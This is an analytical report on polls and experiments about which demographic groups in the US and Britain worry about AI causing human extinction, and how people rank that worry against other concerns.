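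### Could affluent white men be an exception?

The table has no row for affluent white men, the group in the critics' claim. They could be unusually worried even though men, white people and high earners as groups are not, but the figures for high earners make this unlikely.

Affluent white men could be modestly more worried than everyone else, but they can't be dramatically more worried. Of the 254 respondents with family incomes of $100,000 or more, 15% were very concerned, which is about 38 people if we ignore weights. Suppose that 100 of the 254 were white men and that 30% of them were very concerned. Then only 8 of the other 154 high earners, who would be women and men of other races, could have been very concerned. That is about 5%, which is hard to believe when the share was 20% among women in general and at least 25% among Black and Hispanic respondents.

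### The people who were not sure

People without a degree were only 3 points more likely than graduates to be at least somewhat concerned, partly because more of them were unsure (22%, compared with 10% of graduates). Among those who chose one of the other four answers, 59% of people without a degree and 47% of graduates were at least somewhat concerned, a gap of 12 points with a margin of error of about 9.

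The same calculation gives 57% for women and 53% for men. By race, it gives 63% for Hispanic, 58% for Black and 51% for White respondents. It gives 60% for people with family incomes under $50,000 and 48% for those with $100,000 or more. The differences by sex and race are still within their margins of error, but the difference by income is not.

Leaving out the unsure respondents means assuming that they would have split like the others in their group, which may be wrong. Someone who has never thought about AI and extinction is probably not worried about it, and counting the unsure as unconcerned gives the nearly equal figures in the first table. The truth is probably in between, in which case people with less education and income worry somewhat more than graduates and high earners do. The better-off groups are not more worried however the unsure respondents are counted.

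### Do some groups simply pick the strongest answer?

Two people who are both moderately anxious may choose different answers, one "very concerned" and the other "somewhat". If some groups choose the top answer more readily than others, a gap in that answer may reflect how they use the scale rather than how worried they are. This objection is serious here because the differences by race appear in the top answer and nearly vanish when the top two are combined.

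Black respondents were more likely than White respondents to say they were "very concerned" about extinction, but not about two other subjects in the same poll. This suggests that they did not have a general habit of choosing that answer. YouGov also asked about 15 possible results of AI, using the same five answers, and gave each respondent a random ten of them. Among Black respondents, 46% were very concerned about the concentration of power in technology companies, compared with 47% of White respondents. For AI reinforcing society's biases, the figures were 34% and 37%.

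Answers to other questions leave open the possibility that part of the 11-point gap on extinction reflects a mild tendency among Black respondents to choose the first or strongest answer. When YouGov asked how far people trusted AI to provide accurate information, 24% of Black respondents and 9% of White ones chose "a great deal", the first answer on the list. Black respondents were also more likely to choose the first answer when YouGov asked whether AI would be good for society (14% against 6% for "very positive"). But they were much less likely to choose "much more regulated" (30% against 51%), which was also first on its list, so they clearly don't favor the first or strongest answer on every question.

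The check is less conclusive for Hispanic respondents. They were more likely than White respondents to be very concerned about human dependency on technology (62% against 48%), the replacement of jobs (58% against 43%) and the loss of face-to-face contact (58% against 48%), but differed little on weapons, mental health and bias. The average gap across these six subjects was 7 points, compared with 13 for extinction. Hispanic respondents may worry more about many effects of AI, including extinction, or they may be readier to say "very concerned". With only about 100 Hispanic respondents for each subject, the sample is too small to distinguish between these explanations.

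Random clicking alone would not explain why 25% of Black and 27% of Hispanic respondents told YouGov they were "very concerned". The question had five answers, so even if all of these respondents had clicked at random, the expected share would have been about 20%. Careless answering could produce the higher figures only if some people habitually clicked the first answer.

Respondents can also mean different things by the same answer. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, pointed out that a respondent who says "very concerned" may mean that extinction is likely, that it would be terrible, or that the thought makes them anxious. If groups differ in which of these they mean, they will give different answers even when their beliefs are the same.

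### Disliking AI and fearing extinction

Many more polls ask whether AI is good or bad than ask about extinction, but answers to the first question can be a poor guide to who fears extinction. In the April 2026 poll, 48% of White respondents expected AI's effects on society to be negative, compared with 39% of Hispanic and 30% of Black respondents, yet White respondents were the least likely of the three groups to be very concerned about extinction. The 18-point Black-White gap in negative expectations is well beyond its margin of error of about 11 points.

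General pessimism about AI is also a poor stand-in for worry about extinction when comparing women and men. In this poll, half of women and 40% of men expected AI to have negative effects on society, a gap too large to attribute to chance, but the shares with some concern about extinction differed by only one percentage point.

Income is the exception, since lower-income respondents were both more negative about AI and more often very concerned about extinction. General attitudes showed a similar divide in a Fox News poll, in which 54% of voters with household incomes of $100,000 or more had a favourable opinion of AI, compared with 43% of all voters. Among women without a college degree, 60% had an unfavourable opinion.

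A group may be less negative about AI and yet more often very concerned about extinction partly because people who find AI impressive can also find it dangerous. In the April poll, a third of Black respondents trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, compared with 21% of White respondents. Just under half of Black respondents and of Hispanic respondents thought that AI systems were already conscious or would become so, compared with 36% of White respondents.

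*From tools to thieves*, the study of metaphors for AI in which non-white participants were more trusting, examines this combination more closely. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the researchers recruited 12,933 Americans through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. They asked participants to complete the phrase "AI is like", then asked three more questions to measure trust. They used a language model to help sort the answers into 20 common metaphors and score each one for warmth, competence and resemblance to a person.

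*From tools to thieves* found that non-white participants' metaphors scored higher on all three. White participants were more likely to compare AI to a search engine, which people use and control, whereas a genie or a god has a will of its own. Someone who pictures AI as a genie or a god could easily trust its answers and also think it capable of ending the world, but this is a guess, because the researchers didn't ask about extinction. The study also found that women trusted AI less than men and were less willing to use it, in line with their gloomier view of its effects in 2026. Some earlier research found no effect of race on attitudes to AI, so the racial difference in trust is less firmly established than the gender difference.

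People who use AI often are more likely to worry about extinction than those who never use it, which is another reason not to treat dislike of AI as fear of it. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports a similar pattern in a late 2024 poll, with concern at 36% among all adults and 49% among people who claimed to know a great deal about AI.

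By contrast, heavy users of AI are less negative about it in general. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,320 adults from a panel that University of Pennsylvania researchers recruited by probability sampling. In June and July 2026, 54% of those who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. The polls compared here were taken up to three years apart, and many people began using AI in that time. Still, heavy users seem to like AI more than other people do without necessarily fearing it less, and a single question about whether AI is good or bad would miss this.

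### Earlier and later polls

YouGov has asked about AI and extinction since April 2023, when 46% of 20,810 adults said they were at least somewhat concerned. Critics complained that YouGov had first asked about machines overtaking human intelligence and had mentioned a letter warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". So YouGov asked 1,000 people the question again that month without this introduction, and let them say that extinction by AI was impossible before asking how concerned they were. Again, 46% said they were at least somewhat concerned.

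This makes it unlikely that the order of the questions created the concern, though naming a cause does seem to raise it somewhat. In the second poll, only 43% were concerned about humanity ending for any reason, fewer than were concerned about AI ending it. Anyone concerned about AI ending humanity should also be concerned about humanity ending, so some people's concern must have appeared when YouGov mentioned AI.

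Concern fell in the following years and then recovered. It was 36% in late 2024 and 37% in March 2025, when YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 1,132 adults. By late June 2025 it had reached 43%, including 16% who were very concerned (YouGov, 2025). In April 2026 it was 45%, about where it started.

More recent polls suggest that concern has grown further, at least in some groups. The share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by about September 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed about the same, at 45% and then 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar divide on a broader question that month, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI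 very serious.

At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, 38% of them very concerned. YouGov's figure in April was 45%, but some of the difference comes from the form of the question. Only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer, while 18% of YouGov's were not sure. Without the unsure respondents, YouGov's figure would be 54%. Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten" is also a weaker phrase than YouGov's "will cause the end", and so easier to be concerned about. Public warnings about rogue AI agents shortly before Quinnipiac's poll may have raised concern too. Even so, a worry that nearly three-quarters of adults express is hard to describe as limited to an elite.

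These later polls show that worry is widespread, but they don't establish that the racial gaps of April 2026 are lasting. YouGov's articles on the 2023 and June 2025 waves either give only the total for extinction concern or break it down by age and use of AI, not by race or gender. Until another wave shows the same racial gaps, they remain a promising result from one poll.

The gaps by race and education may change, since the age gap disappeared within three years. In the second poll of April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about extinction from AI, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. The larger poll earlier that month, with 20,000 respondents, had also found a strong effect of age. Three years later, 43% of the younger group and 44% of the older group were concerned. Because concern had fallen among the young and risen among the old, the national total barely changed.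 The race gap could also disappear, or it could grow. If concern keeps rising only among liberals, the education gap may shrink, since many liberals are graduates.

The growing political divide also bears on the theory of identity-protective cognition, which suggested that conservative white men would dismiss warnings that seem to call for regulating an industry. In 2023 there was no sign of this pattern, and conservatives were if anything slightly more concerned than liberals. A divide has since opened in the direction the theory predicts, but it opened because liberals became more worried, not because conservatives began to dismiss the danger. The figures also don't separate white men from other conservatives.

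### What the 2023 surveys found about women and men

There is more evidence on gender. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults through Prolific. It used a statistical model to estimate answers by age, sex, race, income, education and party, then weighted the estimates by each group's share of the population. This method can correct for a volunteer sample that has too many young graduates, for example, but not for other ways in which volunteers differ from the population.

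Women were more cautious than men on several questions. While 51% of adults supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% opposed it, men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose it. Women were more likely to want a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and less likely to expect AI to do more good than harm. Support for both the pause and regulation outweighed opposition in every group Rethink Priorities examined.

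Women in this survey were more likely than men to want a pause, even though they were more doubtful that AI would become more intelligent than people. Most warnings about catastrophe are based on the assumption that it will. Experiments have since examined the reasons for such differences.

Everyday worry about AI varied little between groups. When Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves or society, 72% said a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% said a lot or more. People with no education beyond high school were slightly more likely than others not to worry at all, and people with higher incomes were slightly more likely to worry a little instead of not at all. These slight differences are in the direction the critics would expect, but they are between no worry and a little worry, and the question covered all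 of AI's negative effects, including those on jobs.

The low level of daily worry suggests that telling a pollster you are concerned can mean little more than taking a bad possibility seriously. The same month, 46% of Americans told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race, but most of them can't have been thinking about it often. Rethink Priorities also found that only 9% of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50.

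Demographic differences also explain little of the variation in how much individuals worry about AI. Clearer Thinking, which runs online psychological studies, asked people about 16 worries about AI. A model that predicted their overall concern from their characteristics explained only 8% of the variation. Women and more spiritual people were slightly more concerned, and political alignment made no significant difference.

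### Technology workers and Harvard students

The critics' claim is also about social position, and the technology industry is the most obvious place to look for an elite worried about the technology it builds. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adults how concerned they were that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. Of those who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 41% of all adults.

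In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), 5% of respondents worked in the technology industry and 11% had done so earlier, about 350 people in total. This group was more likely than adults overall to say they were unconcerned (51% against 45%), because fewer of them were unsure. Among people with an opinion, 46% of the technology group and 48% of all adults were concerned, a difference within the group's margin of error of roughly 7 points.

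The comparison has two weaknesses. The phrase "a technology" could refer to a nuclear weapon or an engineered virus as easily as an AI system. People who have ever worked in the technology industry also include salespeople, accountants and help-desk staff, very few of whom have built an AI model. The poll shows that people who have worked in the industry are not, as a group, more afraid of extinction, but it doesn't measure what the few thousand people at the leading AI companies believe.

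About 40% of Harvard undergraduates, a different kind of elite, agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters a year earlier. Some of this gap may be due to timing, since the voters answered only two months after the statement appeared. Between April 2023 and late 2024, the share of Americans who told YouGov they were concerned about extinction fell by 10 points. If agreement with the statement fell by as much, about 60% of voters would have agreed in 2024, still well above the share of students.

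A second group at Harvard gave very different answers. In March 2026 about 180 people attended a public lecture there by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superhuman AI. The lecture was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Before he spoke, the organisers put the same statement to the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 93% of the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the lecture already agreed with it. The typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at between 40% and 60%.

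Only four of the 89 people were undergraduates. About half worked outside universities, and the rest included retired people, graduate students and academics. Views did not differ significantly between those who belonged to a university and those who did not. They had all chosen to spend an evening on a lecture with that title, so their near-unanimity about extinction is a poor guide to educated opinion. Most of the undergraduates polled at the same university two years earlier had declined to call extinction a global priority.

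## What people name or rank first

Nearly half of Americans told YouGov in April 2026 that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Two months later, when the American magazine The Argument asked voters for their two most important issues, 6% named AI. Much of the criticism is about priorities, and it could hold even if the critics are wrong about who worries.

In the polls below, neither women nor men put AI catastrophe first. The same is true of Black, Hispanic and white people, and of people on low and high incomes.

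People can easily say yes when asked whether something concerns them, because the pollster supplies the idea and they can be concerned about as many things as they like. In early 2026, 41% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that a technology would end the human race, but 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy. When a question allows only two or three answers, people have to choose. An open question is a stricter test still, because people have to think of AI unaided. Results also depend on whether the alternatives are other ways for humanity to die out, a country's other problems, or other harms from AI.

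### AI among the causes of human extinction

*British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) asked 1,452 British adults on Prolific to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work and weighted the results to match the adult population. They estimate that 58% of British adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, 25% asteroids or other cosmic events, 10% natural disasters, and 9% AI. In an earlier survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, 7% of American respondents and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI in answer to a similar open question.

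In 2023, YouGov gave Britons a list of causes and let them choose up to three. AI was chosen by 17%, nearly twice the share who named it unprompted, even though people chose only about two causes each from the list and most people in the open survey wrote three. Fewer people chose climate change from the list (38%) than named it unprompted (58%). Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI until they see it listed, or may think of it but worry about looking silly.

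Differences between groups were small or uncertain. Men seemed slightly more likely than women to name AI, but there may be no difference. Only about 130 people would have named AI in a sample of this size, too few to detect a gap of one or two percentage points between the sexes. Education had no clear effect. Respondents who were neither white nor Asian were less likely than white respondents to name climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics, but may have been more likely to name AI. The analysis did not include income.

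American results are available by sex, race and income. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adults to choose up to three items from a list of possible causes of human extinction. The table gives the percentage who chose AI (listed as "robots / artificial intelligence"), the percentage who chose nuclear war, and AI's rank among the 11 named causes.

| Group | Respondents | AI | Nuclear war | AI's place |
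|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,128 | 16 | 55 | 5th |
| Men | 488 | 16 | 57 | 5th |
| Women | 640 | 17 | 52 | joint 4th |
| White | 721 | 16 | 57 | 5th |
| Black | 145 | 17 | 45 | 4th |
| Hispanic | 178 | 20 | 50 | 5th |
| Family income under $50,000 | 450 | 15 | 48 | joint 5th |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 292 | 16 | 59 | 6th |
| $100,000 or more | 242 | 21 | 58 | 5th |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 293 | 21 | 61 | 3rd |
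| Aged 65 and over | 216 | 11 | 56 | 7th |

Nuclear war came first in every group. Men and women chose AI about equally often, as did Black and White respondents. The clearest difference was the 10-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups, which is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 8 points.

High earners were more likely than low earners to choose AI, as the critics would expect. But the 6-point gap is within its margin of error of about 8 points, and more low earners said they didn't know (14% against 6%). In the April 2026 poll, low earners were more likely than high earners to be "very concerned" about extinction from AI.

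The table does not rule out that affluent white men choose AI somewhat more often than other people. Suppose that 100 of the 242 high earners were white men, and that the other 142 chose AI at the national rate of 16%. About 28% of the white men would then have chosen it, which is well above average but far below the 58% of high earners who chose nuclear war.

The pattern is similar in other rich countries. YouGov asked the same question that month in nine Western countries, including the United States. In each country, 9% to 16% of people chose AI and 53% to 65% chose nuclear war. Americans were at the top of the range for AI.

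Limiting people to three answers can also make one group name AI more often than another when both think it equally dangerous. Suppose two people both put the chance of extinction from AI at 5%. One puts nuclear war, climate change and pandemics at 10% each, so AI doesn't make her list. The other agrees with her except that he thinks climate change is harmless, so AI becomes his third answer.

In real polls, some groups probably name AI more often partly because fewer of their members name climate change. In the August 2025 poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI, while 12% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats chose climate change. The gap on AI could be chance, but it has appeared elsewhere. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in 2023 for the single most likely cause of extinction, 4% chose AI, including 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats. In Britain, voters for the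 right-wing party Reform UK tended to be the most likely to name AI, and Elsey and Moss suspect this is because they were less likely to choose climate change. Rethink Priorities also found that men differed from women in much the same way as Republicans differed from Democrats. If men sometimes name AI more often than women do, their views on climate change may be the reason.

### AI among a country's problems

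The Argument polled 3,008 registered American voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026 (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Of these, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not list AI.

These figures imply that only about 2% of voters both thought AI would probably wipe out humanity and listed it as a top issue. So about 7% of the voters who expected extinction (2 out of 27) listed AI, compared with roughly 5% of other voters (4 out of 73). Those who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to call AI a top issue. Some of those who listed AI may also have been thinking of jobs or data centres.

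A voter who can pick only two issues may still care a good deal about the third, so "don't care" is too strong. Still, extinction would seem to belong in anyone's top two. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. Or many people who tell a pollster extinction is "likely" may not have thought about it much and may not firmly believe it. Rethink Priorities' finding that most Americans worried little about AI from day to day fits either explanation.

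Other polls put AI even lower. According to Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of 1,012 likely voters chose AI from a list as the biggest issue facing the country, and another 3% put it second. By comparison, 46% put the cost of living first or second.

Every month, Gallup asks a random sample of Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without offering a list. In July 2026, it interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone, and fewer than one in 200 gave an answer it classed as "advancement of computers/technology" (Gallup, 2026). The government or poor leadership was the most common single answer among men and women, white and nonwhite respondents, and people at every level of income and education.

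Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows that the technology category never rose above 1% between March and September 2026. With a total that low, a breakdown by group hardly matters. If affluent white men were a tenth of adults and had given all the technology answers in September, only about 10% of them would have named technology. By comparison, 30% of all adults named the government.

But people rank other threats to humanity just as low among the country's problems. Only 1% told Gallup in September that the environment, including climate change, was the most important problem. Only 2% named war outside the Middle East or fear of war in general, although more than half of Americans had told YouGov a year earlier that nuclear war was among the most likely causes of extinction. Gallup asks about problems facing the country "today", so someone who expects a catastrophe in 20 years might reasonably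 name inflation. Low figures on this question are therefore poor evidence that people dismiss AI catastrophe in particular.

Some of the critics' own priorities also rank low by this measure. In Echelon Insights' poll, 3% of voters put race relations first or second, about the same as for AI. Outside the United States, economic worries are the most common. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) describes a Gallup survey that asked people in 107 countries to name their country's most important problem. The United States was one of only nine where politics came first.

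### Catastrophe among worries about AI

The critics mainly want people to compare AI catastrophe with the harms AI is already doing. Clearer Thinking made this comparison possible in October 2025 by asking 403 Americans, recruited online, to rate their concern about 16 possible problems with AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Travis M.'s *Study Report* lists misinformation first, followed by scams, authoritarian control, job losses, concentration of power and autonomous weapons. Handing over more and more control to AI came 7th, bias and discrimination 10th, and superintelligence 13th. The study defined superintelligence as AI that far surpasses people and gains the power to shape civilisation.

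On average, participants were still more than "somewhat concerned" about superintelligence. The top three concerns were rated clearly higher than the bottom 12, but many of the others had such similar ratings that their order could be due to chance. The three places between bias and superintelligence are therefore weak evidence of a real difference in concern.

People who worried more about any one of the 16 problems also tended to worry more about each of the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. Participants did not seem to trade one worry off against another, which counts against the view that people who fear superintelligence are indifferent to present harms. The critics' argument that newspapers and governments have limited attention could still be right.

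Spirituality was the only trait with more than a negligible link to concern about superintelligence, with a correlation of 0.20. Travis M. counted correlations below 0.15 as negligible, and a correlation of 0.15 would explain only about 2% of the differences between people. Sex, income, education, social class and politics all had correlations below 0.15. Women were somewhat more worried than men about autonomous weapons and about AI making society less equal. Conservatives were less worried about inequality and bias. Clearer Thinking did not test race.

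How much people said they knew about AI made no difference to their overall concern either, although only ten participants called themselves experts. Clearer Thinking also gave a random half of the participants longer descriptions of each problem, including a warning in the superintelligence description that losing control could mean the end of all life on Earth. This half's ratings averaged only 0.14 points higher across the 16 problems, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

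A much larger survey also found people more worried about immediate harms. In late 2025, Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over through YouGov's panel and asked which of 20 possible harms from AI worried them. Job losses worried 64%, becoming unable to think without AI 56%, and misinformation 52%. Between a quarter and a half worried about each of the other harms, including AI "going rogue", which worried fewer people than criminal use, surveillance or terrorism did.

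Job losses ranked first in every state and among both Democrats and Republicans. People with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried about them than people with no education beyond high school. Concern about work therefore doesn't separate poorer or less educated Americans from an elite focused on extinction.

People mention loss of control more often when asked open-ended questions about AI than when asked such questions about the country. In a 2025 survey by Pew Research Center (2025), 57% of American adults rated AI's risks to society as high, and Pew asked them to explain why in their own words. The most common reason was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships. But 17% of this group, or about a tenth of all adults, mentioned people's ability to control AI, almost as many as the 18% who mentioned accurate information. Not everyone who mentioned control had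 catastrophe in mind, since the category also included complaints that society would be too slow to regulate AI.

The strongest support for the critics' view of priorities comes from outside the United States. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer questioned 80,508 users of the company's chatbot, Claude, in 159 countries in December 2025. It asked about their hopes and then about ways AI could develop that would go against what they valued. Existential risk came up in 6.7% of interviews, unreliable answers in 27%, jobs and the economy in 22%, and bias and discrimination in about 5%.

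Users in Africa, South and Southeast Asia, and Latin America raised fewer concerns. Their concerns were more often about unreliability and jobs, and less often about abstract matters such as governance or existential risk. These users had chosen to use Claude and to give an interview, so they may differ a great deal from other people in their regions. In nearly every region, including the rich ones, the most common concerns were unreliability, the economy and loss of human autonomy, broadly defined to include people becoming passive or having to use AI against their will.

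## Experiments on why groups differ and what moves them

Polls can show that groups differ but rarely why, because women and men, or rich and poor, also differ in their jobs, politics and how much they use AI. Experiments partly solve this problem. Researchers randomly assign what each person reads, so any difference between two sets of readers' answers is due to either the text or chance. They can't randomly assign sex or race, but they can check whether the same text affects women and men differently.

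The gender difference most needs explaining. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* analyses an American survey in which women were more concerned about AI, more opposed to its development and more pessimistic about its effects, while identifying as white predicted none of these attitudes. People with higher incomes were also more concerned, which gives the critics some support, although this was concern about AI in general rather than about catastrophe.

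### Women, men and a gamble on jobs

In November 2023, Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues surveyed 3,049 Americans and Canadians from YouGov's opt-in panel, publishing the results in PNAS Nexus in January 2026. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits for themselves and their communities. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*. The gap is about half a point, and both averages are below the middle of the scale. Women's average was 11% higher than men's, which some news reports misreported as women being 11% more likely to think the risks greater.

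Borwein and colleagues proposed two reasons for the gender gap, the first being that women are more averse to risk in general. They measured this by asking people to choose between a certain $1,000 and an even chance of $2,000 or nothing. Both options are worth $1,000 on average, so choosing the certain sum indicates risk aversion. More women than men chose it. Women and men who chose the gamble saw about the same risk in AI, and a clear gap appeared only among people who chose the certain sum.

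The other proposed reason is exposure, meaning how much a person stands to lose from AI at work. Borwein and colleagues used education as a rough measure of exposure, assuming that graduates adapt more easily, and checked it against measures of each occupation's exposure. Among people without a degree, women were more exposed than men, largely because more of them did clerical and administrative work. Less educated people of both sexes saw more risk in AI. But women saw more risk than men at each level of education, and Fortune (2026) reports that they did so whether AI was likely to help them in their jobs or replace them. Exposure therefore explains at most part of the gap between women and men.

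To test the effect of uncertainty, Borwein and colleagues had participants read about an employer considering adopting generative AI, and randomly varied the stated chance that it would create more jobs than it destroyed, from 100% down to 30%. Women and men supported adoption about equally when the chance was 100%, but at 30%, support averaged 2.63 out of 5 among women and 2.98 among men.

A simple model shows why the gap would close when gains are certain. Suppose a person's support depends on $pG-(1-p)L$, where $p$ is the chance of a net gain in jobs, $G$ is how much the person would welcome a gain, and $L$ is how much they would mind a loss. If women and men have the same $G$ but women have a higher $L$, the gap between them is

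$$(1-p)(L_w-L_m)$$

When $p$ is 1, no one can lose, so the gap is zero. When $p$ is 0.3, the gap is 0.7 times the difference in $L$, so the observed gap of 0.35 would mean that women mind a loss half a point more than men do.

Magistro told Northeastern Global News that the gap "really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty" (*Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men*). The experiment fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. Women might have a higher $L$ because they dislike gambles or because their own jobs are at greater risk, and the model gives the same result either way. A 30% chance of a net gain is also a bad prospect, not just an uncertain one. Including a plan that was certain to destroy jobs would have helped separate the explanations. The gap should shrink again for that plan if women mainly dislike uncertainty, and be at its widest if they mainly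 mind job losses.

Women's support for government regulation also rose as job losses became more likely, while men's barely changed, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men*. When answering in their own words, women were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than men to say they didn't know what AI's benefits were.

These findings concern jobs and the general risks of AI, not catastrophe. Borwein and colleagues' explanations may still account for why women in the 2023 Rethink Priorities survey were more doubtful than men that AI would surpass human intelligence but more likely to want a pause in research. People who dislike gambles can want more caution without thinking disaster any more likely. Exposure, by contrast, should matter little for extinction, which would affect everyone. That could be one reason the gap between women and men was only one point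 when YouGov asked about concern over extinction in April 2026.

Risk aversion might also explain some differences by race, since Black and Hispanic Americans tolerated less risk than white Americans in the lottery experiment by Dariel, Ham and colleagues. Borwein and colleagues studied only gender. Researchers have offered rival explanations, based on values and power, for why white men rate other hazards as less risky, but Borwein and colleagues did not test them.

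### Which fears women and men name

The gap between groups on particular fears can be larger or smaller than their gap in general concern. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, Stephany and Duszynski (2026) analysed a British government survey of 9,172 adults from 2023 and 2024. The survey recorded which AI risks people named, though it was not an experiment. The 2024 counts, from 2,549 women and 2,378 men who gave usable answers, give the following results.

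| Risk from AI | Women naming it (%) | Men naming it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Job displacement | 40 | 36 |
| Loss of creativity | 34 | 27 |
| Loss of human agency | 28 | 29 |
| Disinformation | 28 | 29 |
| Data privacy | 23 | 26 |
| Terrorism | 21 | 18 |
| Bias | 12 | 15 |
| Harm to mental health | 11 | 9 |

Women and men named the loss of human agency about equally often, and the one-point difference could easily be chance. This item is the closest to an AI catastrophe, although it could mean anything from relying on a chatbot for everyday decisions to a permanent loss of control. Women named jobs, creativity and terrorism more often than men did. Men were slightly more likely to name bias, the harm that Crawford accused prominent men of ignoring.

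Stephany and Duszynski mainly studied who uses generative AI. In 2024, 20% of men and 15% of women used it at least weekly for personal purposes. Among people who feared a loss of human agency, use was lower for both sexes, at 16% of men and 11% of women, and the gap was about the same. Among people who feared harm to mental health, 33% of men and 14% of women used it that often.

Stephany and Duszynski argue from such patterns and a set of predictive models that perceived risk is more closely linked to AI use among women than among men. Their index of perceived risk covers mental health, climate, privacy and jobs, so the argument doesn't extend to losing control of AI. The survey also can't show whether fear keeps women from using AI or whether people fear AI more because they don't use it.

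A survey with a more dramatic question also found little difference between men and women. Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, measured nine kinds of attitude to AI among 1,151 adults recruited through mailing lists, social media and printed questionnaires. One was fear of a "cybernetic revolt", in which AI systems act on their own or dominate people. Women averaged 3.10 out of 5 and men 2.95, but the gap was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Before that correction, men were more anxious than women about losing jobs to AI, the opposite of what Borwein and colleagues' work would suggest. Uğur and Dursun work at a Turkish university and their sample was not random, so the contrast could reflect the labour market or who answered the survey.

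### Do extinction headlines crowd out other worries?

Hanna and Bender, among others, argue that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments on 10,800 people from Prolific. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

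Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the writing consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

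Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting the data. With that many tests, a few would look significant by chance, so they adjusted their results. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines, in points on each scale. Asterisks mark effects that remained significant after the adjustment.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
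|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 to 10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

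The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If anything, they also made people think it was more capable of causing present harms, rather than distracting them from those harms.

One result favours the critics. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the adjustment (P = 0.051). The third study did not replicate this, finding a rise of 0.11, with a 95% range of roughly −0.18 to +0.40 when calculated from the published figures. A simple average of the two studies is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which is small and compatible with no effect. Hoes and Gilardi summarise their results better in the article, where they report no "consistent evidence" of distraction, than in its title.

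Participants also rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, even when they had just read about extinction. But they rated the impact of both about the same, which is strange if they took the catastrophic outcomes literally. Perhaps a scale that stops at ten can't show how much worse extinction would be, or perhaps people use such scales to express their feelings about a topic without working out the consequences.

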